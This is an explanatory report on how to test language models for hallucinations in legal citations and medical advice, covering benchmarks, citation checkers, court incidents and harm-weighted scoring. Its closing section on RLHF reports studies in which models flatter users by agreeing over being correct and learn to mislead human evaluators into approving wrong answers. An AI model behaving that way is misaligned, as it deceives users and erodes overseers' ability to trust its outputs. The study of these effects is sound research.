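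Across all four models, errors were rarest for the Supreme Court and most common for the district courts. Among the courts of appeals, the models did best on the Ninth Circuit, which includes California, and on three circuits in the north-east. They did worst on the D.C. Circuit, which lawyers often consider the most influential. Among Supreme Court cases, errors were much rarer for the most-cited tenth. They were most common for the oldest and newest decisions, and least common for those from 1953 to 1969. A test built from famous cases would therefore overstate the accuracy of a tool whose users mostly appear in local courts.

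Each false-premise question was about either a dissent by a judge who had not dissented or the year in which a case was overruled, when it never had been. GPT-4 accepted 69% of the false dissents in Supreme Court cases and 53% of the false overrulings. Llama 2 accepted 3% or less, but often because it denied that the case or the judge existed, although all the cases and judges were real. Pairing each false dissent with a genuine one would have exposed these mistaken denials.

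Finally, the researchers tested calibration. They had each model answer each question ten more times and measured its confidence as the share of those answers that agreed with its main answer. The average gap between confidence and accuracy was 6 percentage points for PaLM 2, 10 for GPT-3.5, 19 for GPT-4 and 42 for Llama 2, and all four were overconfident. GPT-4 made the fewest errors but was less well calibrated than PaLM 2 and GPT-3.5.

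### What a hand-check of the labels found

Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026), in *Who Checks the Citations?*, checked 300 of the answers about central holdings by hand, using the subscription database Westlaw. They took one answer per case and preferred those that the contradiction method had not marked as hallucinations. Of the 300 answers, 115 were unmarked and 185 came from contradictory pairs.

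Only 42 of the 300 answers were right, so at least 73 of the 115 consistent answers, or 63%, were wrong. The number is higher if any of the 42 came from contradictory pairs, in which one answer can be correct. The sample was not random, so these figures don't give the models' overall error rates. But anyone who had used the original labels as an answer key would have graded most of the consistent answers incorrectly.

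### Invented citations in newer models

Liu and colleagues at Princeton University also measured how often ChatGPT invents citations when it drafts court documents. They collected real filings that contained AI-generated citations, worked out prompts that could have produced them, and gave the same 92 prompts to eight models, from GPT-3.5 to GPT-5.1. Each had been the default in the free version of ChatGPT. One prompt is a request for an objection on behalf of a woman who says she can't afford the court's filing fee.

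The models produced over 8,000 citations. The researchers looked these up in Westlaw and in CourtListener, a free database run by the nonprofit Free Law Project. They counted a citation as hallucinated if no such case exists or if the name and the reference belong to different cases. For example, one citation gave "In re Grand Jury Subpoenas" as the name of a case at 995 F.2d 348, but the decision on that page is *Malcolm v. National Gypsum Co.*

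| Model | Invented or mismatched citations |
|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | about 25% |
| Best GPT-4o release (mid-2024) | 1.23% |
| GPT-5.1 (November 2025) | 6.57% |

The increase from GPT-4o to GPT-5.1 is statistically significant (p = 0.001). Newer models cite more cases per document and choose less familiar ones, which may partly explain the increase. The typical case GPT-3.5 chose had been cited more than 500 times by other courts, compared with 105 times for the GPT-4o release that chose the least familiar cases. Less familiar cases also take a lawyer longer to check.

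If errors were independent, a draft with 15 citations would contain at least one bad citation 17% of the time at GPT-4o's rate and 64% of the time at GPT-5.1's. These rates exclude real cases that the draft misdescribes, but the prompts came from filings that already contained errors, so they may be harder than average. The results are weak evidence of how later models or tools built for lawyers would perform.

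### Five kinds of citation error

A US citation gives several facts in one line. In *Aves v. Shah*, 997 F.2d 762, 767 (10th Cir. 1993), the decision starts on page 762 of volume 997 of the Federal Reporter, second series. The relevant passage is on page 767, and lawyers call this second page number a pincite. The Tenth Circuit decided the case in 1993.

Liu and colleagues sorted the citation errors that courts had complained about into five types, then built a dataset, LePhantomCite, to test how well AI systems detect each type. The last column gives recall, the share of errors found, for GPT-5 with access to search tools.

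| Error | Example from the dataset or a court filing | Found by GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Case does not exist | "Graham v. Nyquist (1974)" | 100% |
| Name and reference belong to different cases | *Boone v. Vinson* given as the case at 15 F.3d 1338, which is *Cinel v. Connick* | 97.1% |
| Wrong page | Page 511 instead of 514 | 18.2% |
| Wrong words in a quotation | "resides within those exclusions" instead of "falls within those carve-outs" | 82.6% |
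| Case does not support the point | A defamation ruling cited for a requirement that it never discusses | 84.0% |

A database lookup can catch the first two types, but catching the other three requires the text of the opinion, as Liu, Stammbach and Henderson explain in *Can AI reduce burdens on courts by automatically verifying citations?* Page errors are hard to detect because free databases often lack the official page numbers. No system found more than about a quarter of these errors. A checker with access to a commercial database might do much better without any improvement in the model.

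### Testing the automatic checkers

LePhantomCite has 1,300 entries. A thousand are excerpts from federal appeal briefs filed between 2012 and 2021, before lawyers commonly used AI, and the researchers planted errors in half of them. The other 300 are the hand-checked answers about holdings. The five models had to mark every faulty passage in a test portion of 390 entries. In one version of the test, the models could search CourtListener and the web and read opinions, taking up to 30 steps per entry.

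GPT-5 did best, finding 82.8% of the errors with these tools and 63.1% without them. Its F1 score with the tools was 60.5%. F1 combines recall, R, with precision, P, the share of flagged passages that really are faulty:

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

Solving for precision gives

P = F1 × R / (2R − F1) = 0.605 × 0.828 / (1.656 − 0.605) = 0.48

Both scores count passages of text, as this step requires. The paper's own figure for precision is 47.6%, so more than half of GPT-5's alarms were false.

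The recall figure of 82.8% may be slightly too high. Weighting the rates in the table by how often each type of error occurs in the dataset gives about 78%. The overall score counts every flagged passage that overlaps an error, so two flags on one error can count twice. It also gives credit for flagging some doubtful passages but no penalty for leaving them unflagged.

The score for unsupported points may also overstate how well the checkers work. Of the 416 such errors in the dataset, 258 come from the 300 answers about holdings. Those answers share a recognisable format, so a checker that flagged every one of them would catch all 258 errors and raise only 42 false alarms.

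Some false alarms came from gaps in CourtListener, the free database. The test portion contained 129 correct citations that were missing from it. Qwen3.5-27B flagged 66% of them, apparently treating a missing record as evidence that the citation was invented. GPT-5 flagged 24%, and in some other cases found confirmation elsewhere on the web. A few apparent false alarms turned out to be mistakes by the lawyers who wrote the briefs, such as "216 F.3d 659" for "276 F.3d 659", and the researchers corrected their answer key.

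GPT-5 also ran out of steps on 37% of the entries, often after repeating searches that had already failed. No entry had more than 17 citations, and half had two or fewer. The longest brief in the collection had over 1,000 citations, so checking a complete brief could be much harder.

### Why most alarms would be false in practice

About a quarter of the citations in LePhantomCite are faulty (1,107 of 4,499), far more than the share that recent models invented or mismatched in the drafting experiment. As with HalluHard's judge, false alarms make up more of what a checker flags when errors are rarer. If π is the share of faulty citations and f is the share of correct ones that the checker flags, then

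precision = πR / (πR + (1 − π)f)

With π at 24.6%, recall at 82.8% and precision at 47.6%, f is about 30%. The table keeps recall and f fixed and changes only the number of faulty citations.

| Faulty citations per 1,000 | Faulty ones flagged | Correct ones flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 246, as in LePhantomCite | 204 | 224 | 48% |
| 66, GPT-5.1's rate | 55 | 278 | 16% |
| 12, the best GPT-4o rate | 10 | 294 | 3% |

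These estimates are rough because a checker might flag several passages in one citation. The last two rows also leave out misquotations and misdescribed cases, which real drafts contain, so precision would not fall quite so far in practice. A law clerk using such a checker should still expect most alarms to be false. Clearing 278 false alarms to find 55 bad citations may be worthwhile, since the alternative is to check all 1,000 citations, but a clerk who gets used to dismissing alarms may dismiss a correct one.

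### What has reached the courts

In the best-known incident, *Mata v. Avianca*, Judge P. Kevin Castel in Manhattan penalised two lawyers in 2023 for filing a brief full of cases that ChatGPT had made up. *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) reports that appeals courts now quote his remark that "a fake opinion is not 'existing law'" to other lawyers.

The researcher Damien Charlotin keeps a database of court decisions that deal with such material. It held about 712 decisions in December 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025), and 2,334 by 23 November 2026, according to *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026). Most involve people representing themselves, but more than 800 involve lawyers.

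A legal brief can contain invented law even when every case it cites is real. *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a ruling, reported in November 2026, in *Leiske v. Kidd*, a Delaware dispute over legal fees. One side's brief cited real decisions but attributed invented quotations and legal rules to them. When the other side complained, the lawyer admitted using an AI tool and filed a corrected version, which removed the quotation marks but kept the false descriptions. The judge ordered him to pay $2,500. He chaired his firm's AI subcommittee, and a junior lawyer and a paralegal had been responsible for checking the citations.

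In *State v. Smith*, decided on 4 December 2026, Nebraska's Supreme Court found two fictitious cases cited in a criminal appeal. The lawyer could not explain them and denied using generative AI to write the section that cited them, and the court did not determine where they came from. Newsroom America's *THE CAT ANOMALY #22* (2026) points out that a tracker of AI incidents (not Charlotin's) listed the case anyway.

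### Why the counts are not error rates

The number of bad filings isn't enough to calculate an error rate, because nobody knows how many filings lawyers and litigants have drafted with AI. If there were 400 bad filings, the rate would be 4% out of 10,000 such drafts but 0.04% out of a million.

The numerator is incomplete as well. A hallucination normally enters Charlotin's database only if the person filing the document misses it, someone else notices it, the court discusses it in a decision, and Charlotin finds that decision. He includes some decisions in which AI use was alleged but not confirmed. His coverage is best for the United States, where court information is easier to obtain. A British count that reached 100 in October 2026 also combines suspected and confirmed cases (Lee, 2026, *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker*).

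Charlotin's quarterly numbers fell during 2026, from 462 to 435 and then 376, with 117 so far in the fourth quarter. He mainly credits better AI tools. That is plausible, but the numbers would also fall if lawyers checked more carefully or judges lost interest in writing about the problem. The numbers for the latest quarters may also rise. The four figures add up to 1,390, but the total grew by about 1,620 after December 2025, so he has probably added many older decisions late.

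People also made citation errors before they had AI. Legal Theory Blog's *Sobel, Liu & Park on Hallucinated Legal Citations* (2026) gives the abstract of a study of millions of legal filings from 2015 to 2025. About 6% of citations were defective in every year, and the researchers found no spike in invalid ones. They caution that it is very hard to tell hallucinations from human error at this scale. The 6% is not comparable to GPT-5.1's 6.57%, because readers can often still find the right case after a human slip such as a wrong digit, but they cannot find a case that was invented.

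### A test sequence for a legal tool

Hicks, writing for Free Law Project, matches each kind of mistake with a way to catch it. A lookup catches invented cases, careful reading catches misdescribed ones, and a citator, a service that tracks how later decisions have treated a case, catches those that a later court has overturned. A tester can run these checks in order, starting with the easiest, and record which one each citation fails.

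1. **Existence.** Look up the reference. If a free database has no record, try a commercial one before calling the case invented.
2. **Identity.** Check that the name, court and year belong to that reference.
3. **Wording and page.** Search the opinion for the quotation and confirm the page in an edition with official page numbers.
4. **Support.** Have a lawyer read the relevant part of the opinion and decide whether it supports the tool's claim. A statement from a dissent should fail if the tool presents it as the court's ruling.
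5. **Authority.** Check whether the decision binds the court in which the user will appear. A Tenth Circuit ruling does not bind a court in New York, though a judge there may find it persuasive.
6. **Good law.** Run the case through a citator, then read any decision that appears to overturn it.

Software can do most of the first three steps. The fourth takes the most time, and it is the one *Leiske v. Kidd* would have failed. It is also necessary when testing tools that search real documents, because about a third of the legal claims from the two search-equipped models in HalluHard failed that benchmark's source check. *Commit or Abstain?* (2026) cites a Stanford study in which commercial legal research tools hallucinated on 17% to 33% of queries.

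Suppose a tool produces 400 citations. Eight are to cases that don't exist, four give the wrong case name, 20 of the rest have a wrong quotation or page, 37 don't support the point, and 11 are to cases that are no longer good law. The developer could truthfully advertise that 98% of the citations are to real cases, although a fifth fail at some step. A wrong page is much less serious than an invented rule, so the report should give the failures at each step as well as the total.

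The questions should cover several courts and periods, and some should contain false premises. A lawyer should also look for harmful concessions, which no citation check can detect. Hicks cites research in which even the strongest models sometimes conceded points that their client didn't need to give up.

The last step needs its own questions, because a random sample may contain few overturned cases. Dahl and colleagues asked for the year in which the Supreme Court had overruled each of 279 of its decisions, and GPT-4 was wrong on 73% even when given worked examples. A more realistic test would describe a client's problem on which the best-known case is no longer good law, without mentioning that case, and check whether the tool relies on it. A matching question should involve an old case that later courts have criticised but not overruled, so that a tool can't pass by rejecting every old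 case.

A later court may also overrule a decision on one point and leave the rest intact, so a lawyer has to read the reason for a citator's warning to know whether the case is still good law on the point cited. The tester should record the date of each citator search, because a case that was good law during the test may not be by the time someone files the brief.

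## Testing a model for medical work

Testers have fewer settled records to check a model's answers against in medicine than in law. Medical guidelines differ between countries and change over time, and a question may leave out a fact that the answer depends on. Medical errors also vary far more than legal ones in the harm they do, from a misspelt drug name to a fatal dose.

Whether a blood pressure target is correct depends on the guideline. *When Rubrics Fail* (Farrow, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses a target changed from 130/80 to 135/85 as an example of a medical error. In England, however, NICE advises most adults under 80 with high blood pressure to keep home readings below 135/85 and clinic readings below 140/90. Before marking such a figure wrong, the tester has to name the guideline, its date and the patients it covers. If the question doesn't specify whether the reading was taken at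 home or in a clinic, the model should ask or give both targets.

### Exam questions, paired answers and traps

Two well-known benchmarks use single questions. Med-HALT (Pal and colleagues, 2023), whose options Ganesh and colleagues shuffled, tests reasoning and memory. One task replaces the right option in an exam question with "none of the above", and another requires the model to give the title of an article from its link in PubMed, an index of medical papers. MedHallu (Pandit and colleagues, 2025) pairs correct answers to medical questions with hallucinated ones, sorted by how hard they are to detect, and the model must identify the false ones. A good MedHallu score is therefore better evidence that a model can detect hallucinations than that it avoids them in its own answers.

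*MHB* (Lu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tests models on conversations from HealthBench, OpenAI's collection of 5,000 health conversations, and on case reports from published case studies. The benchmark has 4,695 samples and 20,288 grading criteria. Gemini 2.5 Pro added 14 types of trap, including fabricated medical data, non-existent guidelines and outdated treatments, and wrote the criteria for each sample.

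In one conversation, a user reports severe chest pain and sweating. In the altered version, the assistant blames stress and suggests resting at home, and the user then asks how best to rest. A sound answer must contradict the earlier reply and send the user to emergency care. In one of the case reports, a man with a history of cancer has blood in his urine, and the model is asked for the tumour's "CRHI", an index that does not exist.

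Sixty physicians from leading Chinese hospitals reviewed the samples. For each sample, one checked that the trap was realistic, definitely false and matched by its criteria, a second checked the first's work, and two more stepped in if they disagreed. It is therefore fairly safe to assume that the traps are false. But DeepSeek-R1, not the physicians, graded the answers. DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro were also among the six models tested, which could have favoured them, although neither came first overall.

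| Model | Conversations | Case reports | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 16.5% | 34.6% | 29.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 35.7% | 32.3% | 33.3% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 45.4% | 36.0% | 38.8% |
| GPT-4.1 | 35.7% | 53.3% | about 48% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 79.3% | about 48% | 57.5% |
| Qwen3-235B | 51.3% | 62.4% | 59.0% |

The two approximate figures are derived from the others, which imply that case reports carry about 70% of the weight in the combined rate. The first column is the relevant one for a clinic choosing a tool to talk to patients, and there Claude Sonnet 4 failed less than half as often as any other model. For a tool that reads case reports, Gemini 2.5 Pro did slightly better.

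The rate is the share of criteria that a model failed, so an answer that misses one of three criteria counts as 33%. Some criteria also require useful content. The CRHI question requires the answer to discuss kidney function, so a model that rejects the fake index but doesn't mention kidney function fails that criterion without inventing anything. The 29.1% therefore probably overstates how much Claude Sonnet 4 made up. The test also deliberately provoked errors, and developers have since replaced the models tested. Lu and colleagues acknowledge that their measure doesn't account for how severe each error is.

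### When clinicians rank the answers

A hospital might ask its doctors which model gives the best answers. *Quantifying Hallucinations in Language Language Models on Medical Textbooks* (Colelough, Bartels and Demner-Fushman, 2026) compared clinicians' preferences with hallucination rates.

They first gave Llama 70B passages from medical textbooks and had it write a question and answer from each. Medically trained annotators found hallucinations in 1,090 of the 5,543 pairs, or 19.7%. That is a high rate for a model that was given the source text, but the definition of hallucination was broad enough to include irrelevant content and failures to follow instructions. The paper also reports that 98.8% of the pairs received the top score for plausibility. But the annotators were rating relevance to general medical practice, so the figure doesn't show that the false answers looked convincing.

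In the second experiment, eight models answered the questions. Clinicians ranked the anonymous answers and labelled each one good, okay or bad. Models that hallucinated less tended to get better labels (rank correlation −0.71). With only eight models, a correlation that strong would occur by chance about 6% of the time (p = 0.058), so the link is plausible but not established.

The clinicians hardly agreed on how to rank the answers. Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones, ranged from 0.06 to 0.18 depending on the type of question. Colelough and colleagues describe the agreement as good, but that description fits the three-way labels much better than the rankings. The model a panel prefers may therefore depend heavily on who is on the panel.

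Asking for complete lists was particularly useful for exposing errors. When asked for all the contraindications to metformin, a diabetes drug, six of the eight models left out real ones or added unsupported ones. The models also hallucinated more when asked which drug was *not* safe, as other tests of negation would suggest.

Clinicians agree much more when the question is narrower. Farrow and colleagues planted single errors in model-written answers and asked 12 reviewers, most of them doctors or medical students, whether each error could change the patient's diagnosis or management. Two reviewers judged each of 117 pairs of answers.

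| Planted error | Reviews answering yes | Pairs where both reviewers agreed |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong dose | 100% | 100% |
| Wrong threshold or target | 100% | 100% |
| Advice to wait when the patient needs care | 100% | 100% |
| Missed contraindication | 94% | 89% |
| Wrong diagnosis | 78% | 78% |
| Needless urgent referral | 72% | 44% |
| Invented evidence | 50% | 22% |

Each row is based on only nine pairs, so the exact percentages mean little. One pair helps explain the disagreement over invented evidence. Its planted error was a fictitious registry of 15,000 hair transplants, cited to support a survival figure that was already correct. A physiotherapist thought the error would not change the patient's treatment, while a doctor thought it might persuade the patient to consent.

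### Weighting errors by harm

An error count treats the fictitious registry and a tenfold overdose alike. Doshi (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, proposes a score based on risky language, such as instructions to stop a medicine, doses, urgent referrals and the names of high-risk drugs. Each phrase p has a weight w_p, set by hand according to how much harm it might do. The score for an answer x is

risk score = Σ_p w_p n(p, x) / (1 + log(1 + |x|))

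where n(p, x) is 1 if the phrase appears and 0 if it does not, and |x| is the answer's length in tokens. Dividing by a function of the length keeps long answers from scoring high merely because they contain more phrases.

The score doesn't measure whether the advice is right, as Doshi acknowledges. "Stop taking ibuprofen and go to the emergency room if you see blood" is sound advice for a patient on warfarin, but it contains two kinds of language that the score treats as risky. "Ibuprofen is harmless with warfarin" is false and dangerous, yet it may score lower. Doshi tried the method mainly on three small models, using 200 made-up patient questions, including one about a missed dose of warfarin. The score could help a hospital decide which answers its clinicians should read first, but a high score is not evidence of a hallucination.

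To measure harm, the tester has to find the errors first and then weight them. If n_k is the number of errors at severity level k, and w_k is the weight of that level, then

weighted harm = Σ_k w_k n_k

Suppose two models each answer 1,000 questions, and clinicians sort the errors into three levels.

| Severity | Weight | Errors by model A | Errors by model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minor, such as a false citation for a true claim | 1 | 8 | 40 |
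| Moderate, such as a needless trip to hospital | 5 | 6 | 9 |
| Severe, such as a tenfold overdose | 25 | 6 | 1 |
| Total errors | | 20 | 50 |
| Weighted harm | | 188 | 110 |

Model A makes fewer than half as many errors as the other model but is more dangerous under these weights, which are a judgement. With the other weights unchanged, A scores worse only if a severe error counts for more than 9.4 minor ones. Most doctors would probably set the weight far higher, but the report should print the unweighted counts so that readers can apply their own weights.

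Severe errors are also rare, so it is hard to compare how often the two models make them. Even if both models were equally likely to make them, seven severe errors would split 6–1 or more unevenly about one time in eight. Before rejecting model A, the tester should run more questions of the kinds that can produce severe errors, such as those about doses, interactions and emergencies. Clinicians should also agree on the weights before they see either model's results.

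### Several models working together

Developers sometimes have several copies of a model discuss a case, hoping the copies will correct one another's errors. In *Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Reduce Hallucination in Clinical Tasks?*, Jang, Joshi and Yu (2026) compared a single model with three such arrangements. In the panel, three "specialists" answered separately, and a moderator kept only the conclusions that at least two of them supported. In the debate, three copies read one another's answers and revised their own over two rounds. In the hierarchy, three copies drafted answers and three more rewrote them. In the last two arrangements, one more copy then wrote the final answer.

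The researchers tried each arrangement with four models on three tasks, with 200 items per task. The tasks were medical exam questions, questions about a patient's discharge notes, and finding unsupported statements in patient summaries. A model judge split the written reasoning into atomic claims and checked them, so a system could choose the right answer and still score badly for its reasons. These are the hallucination rates of two of the models on the exam questions:

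| System | GPT-5.4-mini | Llama 3.2 3B |
|---|---|---|
| One model | 15.3% | 29.7% |
| Panel | 13.1% | 32.6% |
| Debate | 14.3% | 35.1% |
| Hierarchy | 13.6% | 32.5% |

Of the 36 comparisons with a single model, four showed a clear decrease in hallucination, eight showed a clear increase, and the other 24 showed no clear change. All four decreases came from GPT-5.4-mini, and the increases came from the other three models. At the 95% level, chance alone would produce about two clear results in 36, so the pattern is probably real.

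Task scores improved in 23 of the 36 comparisons, which could easily mislead a buyer. With DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, the panel reduced claims that a reference contradicted from 5.6% to 4.9%, but claims that no reference confirmed or contradicted rose from 14.7% to 17.4%. Some of these unconfirmed claims may be true, since the judge could search only a limited collection of medical texts, but a doctor reading the panel's reasoning would still have had more statements to check.

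Using seven copies instead of three made almost no difference. Which model wrote the final answer mattered more. When GPT-5.4-mini replaced Llama as the final writer in the hierarchy, contradicted claims on the exam questions fell from 14.8% to 4.4%. But GPT-5.4-mini working alone had a rate of 4.2%, so the Llama drafts did not help reduce contradicted claims.

Jang and colleagues suggest that the benefit depends on how well a model corrects its own text. When they showed each model its flagged errors, GPT-5.4-mini cut its contradicted claims by 53%, while Llama showed no measurable improvement on any type of error. That fits the results at both extremes, but in real collaboration the models would also have to find the errors, which were already flagged for them in this experiment. None of these systems could search for documents, so the results don't cover tools that can.

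### How a model can outscore physicians and still invent facts

In *HealthBench Professional*, Hicks, Trofimov and colleagues (2026) tested models on 525 tasks like those clinicians bring to ChatGPT, covering consultations, writing and medical research. Three or more physicians wrote and revised the grading criteria for each task. Other physicians, matched by specialty, completed the same tasks with web access and no time limit.

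OpenAI published the benchmark in April 2026 alongside a product called ChatGPT for Clinicians, which scored 59.0. *OpenAI claims new ChatGPT model outperforms physicians on clinical tasks*, from Becker's Physician Leadership, reports that the physicians scored 43.7 and that GPT-5.4, the model behind the product, scored 48.1 on its own. OpenAI was testing its own product, but it chose many of the tasks because its recent models did poorly on them, which would tend to lower the models' scores rather than the physicians'.

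Newer models score higher. Nie, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *InclusionMed*, ran the benchmark independently in the autumn of 2026. GPT-6 Astra scored 67.7 on assessment and diagnosis and 63.3 on planning and carrying out treatment, the highest of the ten leading models on both. All ten did better at communicating with patients than at making clinical decisions. The most common weakness was in handling incomplete cases. Seven of the ten models met the criteria for gathering and clarifying information less often than any other criteria. The study did not retest physicians.

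These scores are a poor measure of invented facts, because the criteria cover only what the physicians thought of in advance. Suppose the question is what a patient on warfarin can take for a sore knee, and the two criteria are that the answer advises against ibuprofen and suggests paracetamol. An answer that does both earns full marks even if it recommends ten times the safe dose.

Farrow and colleagues measured how often this happens. They had OpenAI's o3 answer questions from three medical benchmarks, planted one error in each copy of an answer, and graded both versions with the benchmark's own criteria. Their measure, paired AUROC, is

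(pairs where the original scored higher + ½ × pairs that tied) / all pairs

As with ordinary AUROC, a score of 0.5 is no better than guessing. For example, if the original wins 30 of 100 pairs, the altered copy wins 10 and 60 tie, the score is 0.60. HealthBench scored 0.599, and HealthBench Professional scored close to 0.5. Ties were the most common result on all three benchmarks.

One likely reason is that HealthBench Professional has about two criteria per question, compared with 11 in HealthBench. Specific criteria also worked better than general ones such as "the answer is accurate", which leave the judge to rely on its own knowledge. Wrong doses and thresholds were among the errors the scores missed most often, although every reviewer had said these errors could change a patient's care.

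The benchmark's comparison with physicians can still be fair within the limits of its criteria. A doctor may leave out a point that the criteria require, and the criteria would miss a doctor's unexpected mistakes as well as a model's. The comparison therefore cannot establish whether doctors or models make fewer such mistakes.

Farrow and colleagues checked each claim against search results in 380 tied pairs, and caught the planted error that the criteria had missed in about 78% of them. But this method also flagged at least one claim in 55% of the original answers, and nobody verified how many of those flags were correct. A medical tester needs both criteria to find omissions and claim checks to find fabrications.

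*InclusionMed* also includes a stricter test, DxFiles, based on 312 published case records from Massachusetts General Hospital. An answer passes only if its main diagnosis is right and the case supports every other diagnosis it makes. The paper does not give GPT-6 Astra's DxFiles score separately. The model averaged 58.7 over DxFiles and HealthBench Professional, and scored at least 61.4 in every category of work on HealthBench Professional, so it can have passed at most about 56% of the DxFiles cases. The cases were unusually difficult, and some failures may be wrong main diagnoses rather than unsupported extra ones.

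### Evidence from live use

Benchmarks can't show what happens once patients and doctors use a model. OpenAI's *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* (2026) reports that more than 230 million people ask ChatGPT about health and wellness every week. The company's automatic monitoring found that the share of health responses with at least one possible factual problem had fallen by 71% in two months.

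That is probably a real improvement, but OpenAI does not give the rate before or after. A 71% reduction could be a fall from 10% to 2.9% or from 1% to 0.29%. Even at 0.29%, a billion responses would include 2.9 million with a flagged problem. A change in the questions people asked could also have lowered the rate, and the monitor may miss the same errors that other model judges miss.

AI-written notes need a separate test because a false entry can affect care long after the appointment. The tester can record consultations with the patients' consent, have the tool write the notes, and ask a clinician to mark every statement that the recording doesn't support and every important omission. It isn't safe to leave this check to software, because in the experiment by Jang and colleagues, the best system for finding unsupported statements in patient summaries had an F1 score of only about 0.50.

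Doctors usually review such notes before signing them, so the tester should measure how many errors remain after review. The tester can give doctors practice notes with known errors and count how many they correct. If a tool puts a serious error in 2% of notes and doctors correct three quarters of those errors, 0.5% of the signed notes still contain one.

Similar reasoning explains why an error rate is not a rate of harm. For N answers, the expected number of injuries is

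N × e × a × h

where e is the share of answers with a serious error, a is the chance that someone acts on the error, and h is the chance that acting on it injures the patient. Suppose a tool gives 10,000 answers, 1% contain a serious error, and one in ten people who act on such an error come to harm. If users act on 10% of the errors, the expected number of injuries is one. If they act on half of them, it is five, although the tool would get the same benchmark result. A benchmark estimates only e, and only for its own questions.

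The formula also does not count the injuries that a tool prevents. A patient who would otherwise have ignored chest pain may go to hospital because of a model's advice. To find the net effect, researchers would have to compare outcomes, including delayed diagnoses and unnecessary treatment, in similar patients with and without the tool.

### A test sequence for a diagnostic tool

Suppose a hospital wants to test a tool that reads a doctor's description of a case and suggests a diagnosis and next steps.

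1. **Fix the standard.** Choose the guidelines that apply locally and record their dates. Where respected guidelines differ, decide in advance whether to accept both answers.
2. **Collect the cases.** Use past cases with a confirmed diagnosis, and remove the diagnosis and anything written after doctors had made it. Prefer the hospital's own unpublished cases to published ones such as those in DxFiles, which may have leaked. Include ordinary complaints as well as rare diseases, or the test will not reveal needless alarms.
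3. **Make incomplete versions.** Delete a decisive finding, such as the result of a heart tracing in a patient with chest pain. The tool should ask for it, and should still recommend urgent care if the remaining facts call for it.
4. **Vary the cases.** Repeat and reword some of them, negate a finding in others, and plant a false detail in a few, each with a suitable control.
5. **Score the diagnosis and the reasoning separately.** Record whether the main diagnosis is right, whether the tool missed anything dangerous, and whether it added diagnoses that the case doesn't support. Then check the individual claims, starting with doses, thresholds and contraindications.
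6. **Grade the harm.** Have two clinicians independently judge whether each error could change the patient's care and how serious the result might be. They should not know which tool produced the answer.
7. **Run the tool silently.** Let it process current cases without showing its answers to the treating doctors, and compare the two once the diagnosis is clear. Someone should review the answers promptly, in case the tool spots an emergency that the doctors have missed.

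Software can do much of the sorting in step 5, but a clinician must adjudicate in these situations:

- The tool's diagnosis differs from the recorded one, but the facts of the case could support either. The record may be wrong.
- The answer follows a guideline other than the chosen one.
- The software flags a claim about a dose, a contraindication or how urgently the patient needs care.
- The tool advises a patient to wait or to stop a medicine, even if the software found no error.
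- The two clinicians in step 6 disagree, in which case a third should decide.

Two clinicians grading the same error will often disagree. The reviewers in Farrow and colleagues' study disagreed on 36 of 117 pairs, so a hospital with 100 errors to grade should expect to need a third opinion on about 30 of them. If the third clinician cannot settle whether an error is dangerous, the hospital should count it as dangerous and record the disagreement.

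## Whether training on human feedback makes answers more reliable

Testing finds errors in a finished model, but developers can also try to train models to make fewer of them. Nearly every model that a hospital or law firm might buy has gone through post-training, much of which rewards answers that people like. Whether this makes the answers more reliable depends on what the developer rewards and how often the people judging the answers can recognise a false one.

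### From preferences to a trained model

RLHF usually begins with supervised fine-tuning, in which the developer trains the model to imitate good example answers. The second model, which learns people's preferences, is called the reward model. It gives each answer y to a question x a score r(x, y) such that

P(people prefer answer a to answer b) = σ(r(x, a) − r(x, b)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z))

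If people choose a in 70% of comparisons, for example, the gap between the scores should be ln(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85. In the last step, reinforcement learning adjusts the first model to earn high scores, with a penalty of strength β for moving far from where it started. If this step worked perfectly, the model would end up with

π(y | x) ∝ π_ref(y | x) × exp(r(x, y)/β)

where π_ref is the probability of the answer before reinforcement learning and π is the probability afterwards.

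Suppose a patient asks a model how much ibuprofen raises the bleeding rate. The model answers 80% of the time that the rate rises by an uncertain amount, and 20% of the time that it quadruples. The raters don't know the Danish figure, and 70% of them prefer the definite answer. With β at 0.5, training raises the share of that false answer from 20% to 58%. With β at 0.25, the share rises to 88%. A moderate preference among raters can therefore lead the model to give the same answer nearly every time, and no term in the formula depends on whether that answer is true.

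Direct preference optimization (DPO) reaches the same goal without a reward model. Solving the formula above for r gives β ln(π/π_ref) plus a term that is the same for every answer to the question. That term cancels when one answer's score is subtracted from another's, so the developer can train on the pairs directly by minimising

loss = −ln σ(βΔ), where Δ = ln[π(a)/π_ref(a)] − ln[π(b)/π_ref(b)]

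Here *a* is the preferred answer and *b* is the rejected one. The loss falls as *a* becomes more likely and *b* less likely than they were at the start of training. The push to widen the gap is proportional to σ(−βΔ), which shrinks as βΔ grows but never reaches zero. It is 0.5 when βΔ is 0, 0.12 when βΔ is 2 and 0.007 when βΔ is 5.

Raters can favour agreement as well as confidence. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2024) found that people and reward models sometimes preferred a well-written answer that agreed with the user over a correct one. A patient who believes that ibuprofen is safe may rate a model highly for agreeing.

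### The early evidence

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) used multiple-choice exam questions to compare the model's calibration before and after post-training. To compute the expected calibration error (ECE), a tester sorts the answers into bands by confidence, finds the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each band, and averages the gaps, giving more weight to bands with more answers. GPT-4's ECE rose from 0.007 before post-training to 0.074 afterwards, which means the average gap grew from less than one percentage point to more than seven. The comparison covered only one model and one type of question, and it did not separate the stages of post-training.

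Wen and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested how RLHF affects people's judgments of a model's answers. Subjects had a few minutes to assess either answers to questions about long passages or computer programs written by the model. They approved more of the model's answers after RLHF, but the answers were not correct more often. The share of wrong answers that subjects accepted rose by about 24 percentage points for the passages and 18 for the programs.

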